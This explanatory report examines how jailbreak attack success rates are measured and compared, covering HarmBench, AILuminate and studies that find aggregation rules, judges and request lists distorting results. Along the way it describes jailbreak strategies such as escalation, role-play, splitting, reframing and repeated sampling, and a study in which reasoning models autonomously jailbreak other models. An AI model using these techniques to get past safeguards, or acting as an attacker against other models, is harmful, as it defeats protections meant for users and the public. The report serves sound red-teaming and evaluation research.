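# Jailbreak attack success rates: measuring and comparing them in single-turn and multi-turn tests

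## What an attack success rate is and what the two kinds of test do

Developers train AI chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with malware or weapons, and many add filters that screen users' messages and the model's answers. A jailbreak is a message, or a series of messages, that gets past these safeguards. In *Explained*, a November 2026 newspaper guide, Kumari describes users who ask the model to play a character, hide the request in code words or a translation, or split it into smaller steps.

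An attack success rate, usually shortened to ASR, is the share of tries that work:

ASR = successes ÷ trials

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials that succeed, so 23 successes in 100 trials give an ASR of 23%. Each study has to define a success and a trial, and studies differ on both. The ASR also counts every success equally, regardless of how much damage the jailbreak could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a separate framework for scoring that potential damage. According to Kumari, it covers what the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easily people can find and use the jailbreak.

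### The terms, with an example

Suppose a film distributor runs a chatbot about its new detective film and instructs it never to reveal who the murderer is. The chatbot is the target. The request is what the attacker wants, before they disguise it, which in this case is the murderer's name. An attempt is one complete try at getting the name, and a turn is one message from the attacker together with the target's reply.

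In a single-turn attempt, the attacker might write that she is subtitling the last scene and needs the name of the person the detective arrests. If the chatbot declines, the attempt ends and counts as a failure.

In one multi-turn attempt at the same request, the attacker takes four turns. She first asks who the suspects are, and the chatbot lists four. She asks which of them have an alibi, and it names two. She then asks whether the murderer is the gardener or the niece, the remaining two suspects, and the chatbot refuses to answer. Finally, she asks which of those two is free in the sequel, and it says the niece. The chatbot has never named the murderer, but the attacker now knows it was the gardener.

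The judge decides whether an attack succeeded. It can be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into classes) or a second language model with written instructions. A judge that reads the whole conversation will find the secret, which it would miss if it read only the fourth reply, a harmless remark about a sequel.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "behavior" for what this report calls a request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses "goal", and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses "base harmful prompt".

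### From a list of requests to a rate

An attack success rate applies only to the list of requests used in the test, and the same model could have a different rate on another list. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 510 requests, 400 in text alone and 110 that come with an image, after condensing the usage policies of four AI developers into a single summary. They removed or altered requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, because developers have little cause to block those.

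Next, the tester turns each request into attempts. The simplest way is to send the request unchanged, which gives a baseline. Every other attack changes something, usually the wording, either by hand, with a template or with the help of another language model. This step can produce all the messages for a single-turn test, but for a multi-turn test it often produces only an opening message and a plan, because later messages depend on the target model's replies.

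Then the tester sends the messages and stores the replies. The settings used can affect the success rate. Language models normally pick each next token (a word or piece of a word) with some randomness, so the same message can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Mazeika and colleagues switched the randomness off, so the target always produced its most probable next token. They also fixed the length of replies at 512 tokens, because they had found that length alone could change the rate by up to 30% under the keyword-based judging used in earlier papers.

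The judge then marks the response against a standard. Under HarmBench's standard, an attack succeeds if the model did what was asked or clearly tried to, so malicious code counts even if it contains mistakes. This is meant to separate a model's competence from the strength of its safeguards, since otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Classifiers judged responses in 39 of the papers, language models in 35, a simple search for refusal phrases in 14 and people in 13, and papers often combined several of these.

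Last, the tester combines the judgements into one number. Mazeika and colleagues divide the number of successful messages by the number sent. Under Nguyen and colleagues' formula, a request counts as a success if the judge marks any reply to it as a success. The two rules can give quite different rates for the same marked replies.

### Four things that "multi-turn" bundles together

In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) define single-turn as one attacker prompt and one model response, and multi-turn as "iterative interactions where an attacker can adapt prompts across turns". This describes what attackers do reasonably well, but it works less well as a description of an experiment, because moving from a single-turn to a multi-turn test changes up to four things at once.

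The attacker sends more messages, which gives them more room to explain, distract or set a scene. This is the least interesting of the four, and one long message can give them much of the same room.

In a multi-turn test, the target bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. In the film example, the last question makes sense only because "those two characters" refers to something the target had already said.

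The attacker adapted when she turned to the sequel because the direct question had failed, but adaptation does not require a conversation. In Nguyen and colleagues' version of an attack called PAIR, one language model rewrites the prompt, the target answers, and another model judges the answer. The first model learns from the failures and revises the prompt again, for up to three rounds in each of three separate searches. Each new version opens a fresh conversation, so the target never sees the earlier attempts. HarmBench also includes PAIR among its attacks, and its final scoring still uses one message and one reply.

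A multi-turn test also gives the attacker more tries. If a judge checks every reply in a ten-turn conversation and one success is enough, the attacker has ten tries, compared with one in a single-turn test. Chance alone can then raise the success rate a lot. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, probability of succeeding at least once in 90 independent tries, although the attack itself has not improved. They also tested Llama 2, a model from 2023, on 50 harmful requests in their plain wording, with no jailbreak. With one reply to each request, a language-model judge following a published scoring guide found no successes. When the model answered each request 100 times, with no adaptation or conversation between tries, the rate under the same judge was 50%.

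The four come apart in practice, as a comparison of test designs makes plain.

| Design | More messages | History kept | Attacker adapts | More chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message, one reply | no | no | no | no |
| Same message sent many times, each in a new conversation | yes | no | no | yes |
| Message revised after each failure, each in a new conversation | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Fixed script in one conversation, judge marks only the end | yes | yes | no | no |
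| Live conversation, judge marks every reply | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Published comparisons are usually between the first row and the last. Multi-turn rates often come out higher, but readers can't tell from the gap between those two rows which column produced it. This matters to a provider because a cap on retries may help if the extra chances raise the rate, but it does nothing against an attacker who needs only one well-steered conversation.

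### The common strategies

When Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) summarised the Cisco study, it listed five families of strategy behind most of the multi-turn results:

- Gradual escalation: the attacker opens with innocent questions and moves toward the request in small steps.
- Role-play: the attacker gives the model a character or a scene in which the forbidden answer would be in place.
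- Splitting: the attacker asks for the parts separately, each harmless by itself, and puts them together afterwards.
- Reframing: after a refusal, the attacker asks again with a new purpose or from a new angle.
- Contextual ambiguity: the attacker keeps the purpose of the conversation unclear, so that an innocent reading remains open.

The best-known form of escalation is Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024. According to Kumari, Microsoft said Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

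These labels do not correspond exactly to the two kinds of test. Role-play fits in a single message and appears in many single-turn tests. Reframing is a response to a refusal, so a test that stops after the first reply cannot include it.

### How the single-turn test became the standard

Before 2024, researchers who proposed a new automated attack tended to build their own test for it. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different set-ups in the earlier literature, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks. In February 2024 they released HarmBench, which tested 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences with one procedure. By November, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) had included it in *HELM Safety*, a standard collection of five benchmarks from Stanford University, which they ran on 24 models. Most academic papers in the field now report an attack success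 rate, including 66 of the 76 that Wan and colleagues reviewed. Their sample leaves out industry reports and papers that do not describe themselves as red teaming, so the share for the whole field may differ.

HarmBench is single-turn by design. Its formula covers one message, the target's reply and the judge's verdict on that reply. This was a sensible choice for a shared test because researchers can store a message, publish it and send it again later. A conversation that depends on the target's replies is much harder to repeat.

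The other widely used standard is the AILuminate safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It has over 24,000 prompts per language across 12 categories of hazard, and it also stops after one reply. It therefore covers only hazards in the content of a single response, not those that need a longer context or repeated interaction. The summary of the technical paper in MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists the constraints of single-turn interactions among the method's limitations.

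AILuminate's main test uses prompts without jailbreaks. A companion test, the Jailbreak Benchmark v0.5, adds the attacks and reports what MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap: the share of safe replies under normal conditions minus the share under attack. In MLCommons's example, a model falls from 80% safe to 60% safe, a gap of 20 percentage points. If each unsafe reply under attack counts as a success, the same model would have an ASR of 40%. A Resilience Gap therefore shouldn't be compared directly with an ASR from another test, because they measure different quantities. MLCommons found that 35 of 39 text models received lower grades under attack, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes safety performance on AILuminate as dropping under jailbreak attempts across all models tested. These findings can both be true, because a model's score can fall without changing its grade.

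HarmBench still seems to have no multi-turn tests. In May 2026, Conley and Chang described it as exclusively single-turn. SourcePulse's *HarmBench by centerforaisafety*, a third-party copy of the project's code page, is weak evidence for the same conclusion. It dates the last code change to a year ago and lists plans for tutorials and for more methods, models and behaviours, but none for multi-turn tests.

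Other researchers have used HarmBench's requests in multi-turn tests. In 2024 Scale Labs published 537 multi-turn jailbreaks by human testers, containing 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 per conversation. The testers achieved an ASR above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. Because the attacks differed in both the number of turns and whether a person or a program carried them out, the comparison cannot show how much the extra turns contributed.

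The current version of AILuminate also supports only single-turn conversations, according to MLCommons's benchmark page. The page lists the jailbreak test as a v0.5 draft. MLCommons scheduled version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, and the planned improvements include a wider range of attacks and more languages, but not multi-turn tests.

### What people use the rates for

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that researchers use ASRs to argue that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a mitigation made a system safer, or that one attack method works better than another. Each claim supports a decision and requires the tester to hold different things fixed.

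A buyer choosing a model needs all the candidates tested with the same attacks, requests and judge. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a safety index in December 2026, addresses users and decision-makers in this position. The index tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. It also gives credit for answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. FAR.AI, a research organisation, gives buyers a price instead of a rate. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. Two of the four models FAR.AI tested in July 2026 cost under $300 each to jailbreak reliably.

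To test a safety mechanism, meaning anything that is supposed to stop harmful answers, researchers should run the same attacks on the same model with the mechanism on and off. Anthropic reported such a comparison for its Constitutional Classifiers, which check both prompts and replies. According to Kumari, the ASR fell from 86% to 4.4% in tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts.

Showing that one attack is stronger than another requires the reverse, keeping the target fixed and changing the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new jailbreak scores 65% on a system where an older one scores 40%. The new attack succeeded more often in that experiment, but the team wants to claim that it is better in general, including on requests it never tried. That claim requires both percentages to estimate the same quantity, which they don't if the new attack had fifty chances at each request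 and the old one had only one.

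## Defining the rate before running the test

The team with the 65% attack wants to draw conclusions about requests it never tried. Statisticians call the true quantity that researchers want to know the estimand, and the number their study produces an estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues apply both terms to jailbreak tests and explain them with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug live for at least three years, against 40% of those on the standard treatment. The two percentages describe the patients in the trial. Concluding that the drug would help other patients requires an inference about a larger population, and calling it the better drug also requires a judgement, because side effects and cost might matter as well as survival.

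Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak papers commonly compare rates that measure different things. The mismatch is easy to miss because both rates are called "attack success rate". A clinical trial would have the same flaw if it counted survivors after two years in one group and after three years in the other, and recruiting more patients wouldn't fix it.

### Four choices behind every rate

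In their framework, four choices define the success rate to be estimated: success criteria, a distribution of requests, attack conditions and an aggregation rule. The film distributor's chatbot illustrates each one.

The success criteria define which replies count as successful attacks. The distributor might count any conversation from which a viewer could work out who the murderer is, or only conversations that contain the murderer's name. Under the narrower definition, the attacker who asked about the sequel failed.

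The distribution of requests covers every request the rate is supposed to describe and gives each one a weight. Viewers might ask for the victim's name or what happens in the last scene, and some of these questions are much more common than others.

The attack conditions include what the attacker knows, what she is allowed to do and how the target chatbot is set up. She may be able to read the chatbot's hidden instructions. She may have developed her attack on this chatbot (a direct attack) or on a different one (a transfer attack). The most important of the target's settings is the temperature, which controls how much randomness is used in choosing each token.

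The aggregation rule turns the results of several attempts into one result per request. If the attacker tries five times to get the murderer's name and succeeds once, the distributor has to decide whether to count that as a success, a failure or a fifth of a success.

A real test uses a finite list of requests in place of the full distribution, because nobody can send every possible request. It also uses a judge in place of the success criteria, because nobody has a perfect arbiter of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues use separate notation for these substitutes and what they replace, because a tester wants to know how often the target does something harmful, and the judge's verdicts are only evidence about that.

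### Two requirements for a comparison

On this account, two rates support a comparison if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the quantities the rates are meant to estimate (the estimands) are worth comparing. If we knew both true values, we would learn something about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. The second is measurement validity, meaning that each rate measures its own estimand well.

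The trial that compares two-year survival with three-year survival is incoherent, even if the researchers counted every death correctly. A measurement can also be accurate but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that defines harmful behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". The team could measure this without error and still learn nothing about safety.

Confidence intervals and significance tests don't address either problem. They account only for how much a rate might change if the tester repeated the study with another sample. A larger sample narrows the interval, but the interval may still be centered on the wrong number.

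Running exactly the same procedure every time is not enough to make success rates comparable, and it is not always necessary. If a developer trains its new model on a published test, running that test again no longer measures what it did the first time. And a tester who wants to know how often a Canadian service produces abusive text needs separate prompts in English and French, but one definition of abuse for both.

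People who attack a system only to find out whether it can fail don't need to define a rate first. One working jailbreak shows that it can, and they have no rate to compare.

### The formulas, with a small example

Suppose a tester makes K = 5 attempts at each of n = 4 requests. Request A succeeds every time, B and C succeed once each, and D never succeeds. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt j at request i succeeds and 0 if it fails.

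| Rate | Formula | Result in the example (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ₁ | 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on luck |
| Per-attempt | (1/nK) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ | 7 of 20, or 35% |
| Best-of-K | (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢⱼ | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| All-of-K | (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ xᵢⱼ | 1 of 4, or 25% |

The maximum in the best-of-K formula equals 1 if at least one attempt works, while the minimum in the last row equals 1 only if every attempt works.

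The one-shot rate uses only the first attempt at each request. A always contributes a success and D never does, while B and C each have a one-in-five chance that their single success came first. The average over all the possible orders is 35%, so the one-shot and per-attempt rates estimate the same thing, and the per-attempt rate simply does it with less noise. The best-of-K rate estimates something else. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, then:

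- one-shot and per-attempt rates estimate the average of pᵢ
- the best-of-K rate estimates the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ
- the all-of-K rate estimates the average of pᵢᴷ

Best-of-K therefore depends on how the successes are spread across requests as well as on how many there are. On a second model, the same four requests might succeed 2, 2, 2 and 1 times out of five attempts each. Those counts also give a per-attempt rate of 35%, but the best-of-5 rate is 100% and the all-of-5 rate is zero. The second model is less safe against an attacker who can retry freely and recognise a good answer, but the two models are equally safe against one who gets a single try at a request picked at random.

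A best-of-K rate is also incomplete without its K. The first model's expected rate is 45% for best-of-2, 55% for best-of-3 and 65% for best-of-4 if the attempts are drawn at random from the five recorded. A reader can calculate these rates only if the tester kept the result of every attempt. Many testers don't, because the attack stops at the first success, which the formula in Nguyen and colleagues allows. Stopping early leaves the best-of-K rate unchanged but distorts the per-attempt rate. If B and C had each first succeeded on the third attempt, a tester who stopped early would have seen three successes in 12 attempts, a per-attempt rate of 25% instead of 35%.

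*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the newest version of MLCommons's jailbreak test, uses the per-attempt approach. It tested eight open-weight models with single-turn attacks and found that 18.65% of replies were unsafe under attack, compared with 11.08% when the same requests were sent undisguised. The 18.65% covers eleven attacks. If a request had counted as a success when any of the eleven attacks worked, the rate could not have been lower and might have been much higher.

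Papers name these rates inconsistently. Chouldechova and colleagues use "Top-1" for the rule that a request counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. The paper on GPTFuzzer, an attack tool, uses the same term for the success rate of the single best prompt template across all requests. Suppose that, out of four requests, one template breaks A and B and another breaks A and C. The rate is 75% under the any-success rule but only 50% for the best single template. A team that picks its best template on the same requests it reports on also inflates its rate, because some of that template's lead will be luck that would not repeat on new requests.

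### What 392 chances can do

Chouldechova and colleagues trace one published claim to its aggregation rules. In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, which keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control the model's random choices. They compared it on Llama 2 13B Chat with GCG, which searches for a string of characters to attach to the request. They reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

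For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search on each request and collected one reply to the final version. For their own method, they drew eight replies from each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring program picked the most promising reply, and the judge marked that one. GCG's 0.31 is therefore a single-reply rate, while the 0.89 for their own method is in effect a best-of-392 rate.

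If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% over 90 tries and 98% over 392. By the same arithmetic, a chance of only about 0.56% per reply, if it were the same for every request, would be enough to produce a rate of 0.89 over 392 replies. A high overall rate can therefore come from a very low chance of success per reply. This calculation doesn't estimate what actually happened, because the real replies came from different settings and the real requests differed in difficulty.

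For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the 500 versions that GCG produced during its search, getting a reply to each, and counting the request as broken if any reply succeeds. Nobody can do this afterwards from a published percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the available logs weren't detailed enough. Their literature review also found many papers that define the ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the released code.

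The rerun used the same 100 requests and 49 settings, with 49 replies per request from each setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes hardly moved the average, but they raised the best-of-49 rate because a request with even a small chance of success per try will usually succeed at least once in 49 tries.

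This partly contradicts the original claim that some settings make models more vulnerable. On the 13B model, the rate rose because high randomness was combined with many tries and a rule that counted any success. The 7B model fits this explanation less well, since its one-shot rate rose noticeably with temperature. The 0.2 is also below the 0.31 for GCG. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they don't prove that GCG is the stronger attack, but they leave little support for the opposite conclusion.

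#### Plain repetition as a rival

In the second case, a 2024 paper by Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Each method got roughly 50 tries at a request and succeeded if any one of them worked. The baseline, which was the undisguised request, got one try.

Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline the same advantage. They took the 160 requests published by Chu and colleagues and drew 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in Chu and colleagues' comparison, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. On this model, Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the one-try baseline and 88%, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points, for the best of their 17 attacks. Many of the other attacks scored much lower, most of them below 60%.

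Chouldechova and colleagues do not call this a near-tie between the best attack and no attack, because they used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, and that difference could account for part of the five-point gap or hide a larger one. They do expect the two judges to agree on most replies. They conclude that elaborate jailbreaks may do about as well as repeating the question, and that anyone who proposes a new attack with a best-of-K rate should first show that it beats K plain repetitions. A stronger baseline would make a small random change to the wording before each repetition.

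This result may not carry over to other settings. The temperature of 2.0 was twice the highest value that Huang and colleagues had tried, and a provider's service may not let an attacker set it that high. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. The result is a warning about how to run a baseline, but it provides little evidence of how often repetition works against current models.

#### A ranking that turned around

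Nguyen and colleagues show how much budgets can change a ranking. On Vicuna, another model from 2023, they compared an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story with one that has a model reword it repeatedly. The story attack got one reply per request. The rewording attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, so it could get up to 25 replies, and the judge considered the final version from each search. Under their language-model judge, the rewording attack had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the story attack.

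The next comparison allowed each attack at most five candidate replies. This raised the story attack from one reply to five and cut the rewording attack from five searches to one. With this limit, the story attack led by 50 points.

The number of searches and the number of replies changed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. With 50 requests and no significance test, the exact margins are also uncertain. But a swing of 82 points (calculated) is unlikely to be due to chance, and a reader who saw only one of the two tables would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which attack is better. Giving both attacks the same number of replies still doesn't make the comparison equal in every respect, because the rewording attack needs extra model calls to produce each new version and GCG needs heavy computation before it sends anything.

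### Whether the requests are harmful

The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues often succeeded when sent once without any disguise, from 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, such as adult content, the undisguised rate on certain models was between 80% and 94%. Either these models had almost no safeguards or many of the requests contained nothing to refuse, and no aggregation rule can fix either problem.

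Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found the second explanation more convincing. One request is for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering them would not violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading.

They checked the ten requests in the "Political Activities" category against the version of OpenAI's usage policy that was probably in force at the time. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two clearly harmless requests. Many of the ten begin with "Can you" and leave out details that a real task would need, so a model can reasonably take them as questions about its abilities. The clear violation asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it in the sample answers that Chu and colleagues published. Chu and colleagues had reported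 that this category had the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, above 0.80, despite an explicit ban in OpenAI's policy. That rate seems to mostly measure how often the models answer ordinary questions about campaigning.

The two harmless requests ask for policy proposals and for social media posts for a campaign, without naming the candidate or the issues. Llama 3 replied by asking for more information. A single-turn test ends there, with no harmful output. In a multi-turn test, the user could supply the details, and the next reply might well break the policy. A list of requests that suits one kind of test may therefore be invalid for the other.

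Harmless requests inflate every model's attack success rate and shrink the gaps between models. Suppose 40 requests on a list of 160 are harmless and every model answers them. Two models that comply with 10% and 50% of the other 120 would score 32.5% and 62.5%, which reduces the gap between them from 40 points to 30. A new safety measure would also look less effective than it is, because it couldn't bring the rate below 25% unless it made the model refuse harmless requests.

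The undisguised rate is an easy check for this. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, none of the 50 undisguised requests worked on Llama 2 or Qwen3 at the first reply, but 24% worked on Vicuna under the same judge. A high rate on one model and a rate of zero on the others suggests that the one model is weak. High rates on every model, as with the 160 requests, are a reason to check the requests themselves.

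### Difficulty and weights

Testers also choose requests for practical reasons, and their choices affect the rate. If they keep only requests that most models refuse when asked plainly, the success rate for plain requests will be low by design, and nearly every success will be due to an attack. If they keep requests that models already tend to answer, the success rates with and without an attack will both rise. Either policy is acceptable, but the rate then describes only the requests they kept.

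Maple and colleagues selected 264 requests in this way. They first looked at how several systems responded to the candidates, and then people checked which requests could be turned into jailbreaks. Their rates of 11.08% and 18.65% therefore describe a screened list and should not be taken as the share of all harmful requests that models would answer. Comparing results with and without the attacks is much more reliable than using either rate alone, because both conditions use the same 264 requests. They also keep the attack prompts secret, partly to stop developers from tuning their models to the test.

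The list has 24 requests for each of eleven hazards, including indiscriminate weapons, defamation and sexual content. An overall rate on such a list weights every hazard equally, regardless of how serious it is or how often people ask about it. Different weights could change which of two models has the lower rate. Suppose one model complies with 10% of requests about weapons and 40% of requests about private data, while another complies with 30% of both. With equal weights, the first has the lower rate, 25% against 30%. If the weights match real use and nine in ten real requests concern private data, the first model's rate rises to 37% while the second's stays at 30%, though the first is still much better for anyone concerned mainly about weapons.

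Comparing the categories with one another is even harder because nobody has calibrated their difficulty. To use an analogy from Chouldechova and colleagues, a model may have faced a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate. A higher rate for adult content would then reveal little about the model. Comparing the categories makes sense if both lists of prompts are samples of what users actually ask. The rates then show which kind of harm happens more often in normal use, although they still don't show that the model's safeguards are weaker there in any absolute sense.

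An average over models can hide as much as an average over hazards. In Maple and colleagues' test, the share of unsafe replies rose under attack by an average of 7.57 percentage points. For the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the average rise was about 21 points. If all eight models counted equally, these figures imply an average change of about zero for the five larger ones, three of which gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues caution that three small models are too few for firm conclusions and that the decreases could come from the judging or from models that failed to understand the disguised requests. Still, the overall average would be of little use to someone choosing among these eight models.

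### What the 97.14% counts

In 2026 Financial Express reported that AI models had jailbroken other AI models with "an overall 97.14% jailbreak success rate across the tested combinations". It warned readers not to treat this as a universal rate, but the phrase still wrongly suggests that about 97 in 100 combinations of attacker and target ended in a jailbreak.

The figure comes from Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver's *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). They told four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to jailbreak nine target models in ten-turn conversations. Every attacker tried all 70 harmful requests on every target, which makes 36 conversations and 360 replies per request. Three language models scored every reply for harm from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak.

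Hagendorff and colleagues report that their method reached the top score on 68 of 70 requests, a success rate of 97.14%. They counted a request as broken if any attacker got a top-scoring reply from any target, at any point in any of the 36 conversations.

The other rates in the article confirm this reading. The most successful attacker, DeepSeek-R1, broke 90% of the requests against at least one target. Grok 3 Mini broke 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71.43% and Qwen3 235B 12.86%. The average of these four rates can't be as high as 97.14%, but the combined rate can be if a request counts as broken when any attacker succeeds against any target. All the rates correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 70.

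The per-target rates are more useful to anyone interested in a particular model. The main text gives them for seven of the nine targets, leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Target model | Requests broken by at least one attacker | Out of 70 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% | 43 |
| o4-mini | 34.29% | 24 |
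| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% | 23 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% | 2 |

Providers have since replaced most of these models, but the spread between them is still informative. In the same experiment that produced the single figure of 97.14%, attacks succeeded on 63 requests against one target and two against another. Even these rates favor the attacker, because each pools four conversations, or 40 replies, per request.

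The share of individual conversations that succeeded must be lower again. An attacker can't succeed in a larger share of its conversations than the share of requests it succeeded on at least once, so the average over the four attackers was at most about 65% (arithmetic). The rate per reply was an order of magnitude lower. In the worst category, cybercrime, 7.89% of replies received the top score, compared with 2.31% in the best, drugs and substance abuse, so the overall rate is between the two. All of these figures are correct, and the 97.14% is a fair summary for an attacker who has four reasoning models and doesn't mind which of nine targets supplies the answer.

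The two control experiments need the same care. In one, Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly to the targets, and the highest share of top scores was 4.28%, for DeepSeek-V3. That control allowed one reply per request, while the 90% in the table allowed 40, so the difference reflects both persuasion and the extra chances. In the other, they replaced the reasoning attackers with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, and got four top scores in 900 replies, or 0.4%. Those 900 replies correspond to only ten requests, and the four top scores could mean that anywhere from one to four of the ten were broken, a rate of 10% to 40%. The figure to compare with that range is DeepSeek-R1's 90%, not the 97.14%. The reasoning model is still far ahead, but by a much smaller margin than 0.4% against 97.14% suggests, and the comparison rests on only ten requests.

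Hagendorff and colleagues decline to compare their rate with those of other studies, noting that researchers use different methods to decide what counts as a jailbreak. They also found many redundant or nonsensical items in existing lists of requests, so they wrote new ones with the help of a language model and checked them by hand. Except in the direct control, the targets did not receive these requests as written. The attacker received each request in its instructions and worded its own messages, in a conversation that opened with "Hi!".

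## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

Hagendorff and colleagues had language models score each reply and counted only a score of 5 as a jailbreak. If they had also accepted a 4, or had asked people to do the scoring, the same conversations could have produced a different success rate. A tester therefore has to know what a judge counts as a success and how often it applies that standard incorrectly.

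### What different judges count

Early jailbreak studies judged success by searching replies for refusal phrases. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes the usual rule, under which an attack counted as successful unless the reply began with a phrase from a fixed list. This method costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same text, but it checks only how the reply begins.

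In the film example, the murderer is the gardener. Suppose the attacker asks who the murderer is and the chatbot gives one of four replies.

| Reply | No refusal phrase at the start | Model complied | Attacker got useful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't reveal that." | no | no | no |
| "What a film! Have you heard the soundtrack?" | yes | no | no |
| "The cook did it." | yes | yes | no |
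| "I'm sorry, I shouldn't say this, but it was the gardener." | no | yes | yes |

The first two standards both give an ASR of 50%, and the third gives 25%. But the first two disagree on half of the replies, so two judges can produce the same rate while counting different replies as successes.

Trained classifiers either estimate whether a text is harmful, as moderation classifiers do, or judge whether a reply fulfils the request. These judgements can differ because, as Mu points out, a reply can be full of toxic language without answering the request, and a harmful answer can be polite. HarmBench's classifier is of the second kind. It is a version of Llama 2 13B, further trained for this task, that reads the request and reply together and predicts whether the reply is an instance of the requested behaviour.

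When a language model judges the replies, its prompt sets the standard for success. JailbreakBench, a public test collection, has the judge give one overall verdict. JailbreakRadar, the later name of the comparison by Chu and colleagues, counts a reply as a success if it adds something beyond the prompt, provides or expresses willingness to provide some of the requested information, and stays relevant to the original question. The reply can be incomplete or presented as fiction.

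Graded rubrics break the verdict into parts. StrongReject gives refusals a zero and rates every other reply on how convincing and specific it is. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences relevant to each, scores them on five levels and adds up the weighted scores. The total runs from 0 to 1, and 0.25 or more counts as at least a partial success. These rubrics come closest to measuring useful content, but a judge that can't check the facts may still give a high score to a confident wrong answer.

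Human labellers can apply any of these standards, so their labels also need a definition of success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and treated 3 and above as harmful. A 3 meant partial compliance with significant caveats or missing steps. The labellers ignored whether the instructions would work, so "The cook did it" would be a success on this scale.

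The standard for success can reverse the ranking of models by ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the ASR was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Determining which judge was more accurate requires first defining what should count as a success.

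### How judge errors change the rate

Once the standard is fixed, a judge can still miss real successes or mark real failures as successes. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures it marks as successes.

Let α be the true success rate, so that out of N replies αN are real successes and (1 − α)N are real failures. The judge will mark about TPR × αN of the first group and FPR × (1 − α)N of the second. Adding these and dividing by N gives the rate the tester should expect to see:

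expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The formula assumes one verdict per trial and the same error rates for every reply from a given system.

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two equally safe systems, A and B. Attacks on each succeed half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. But the expected measured success rates are 46% for A and 60% for B.

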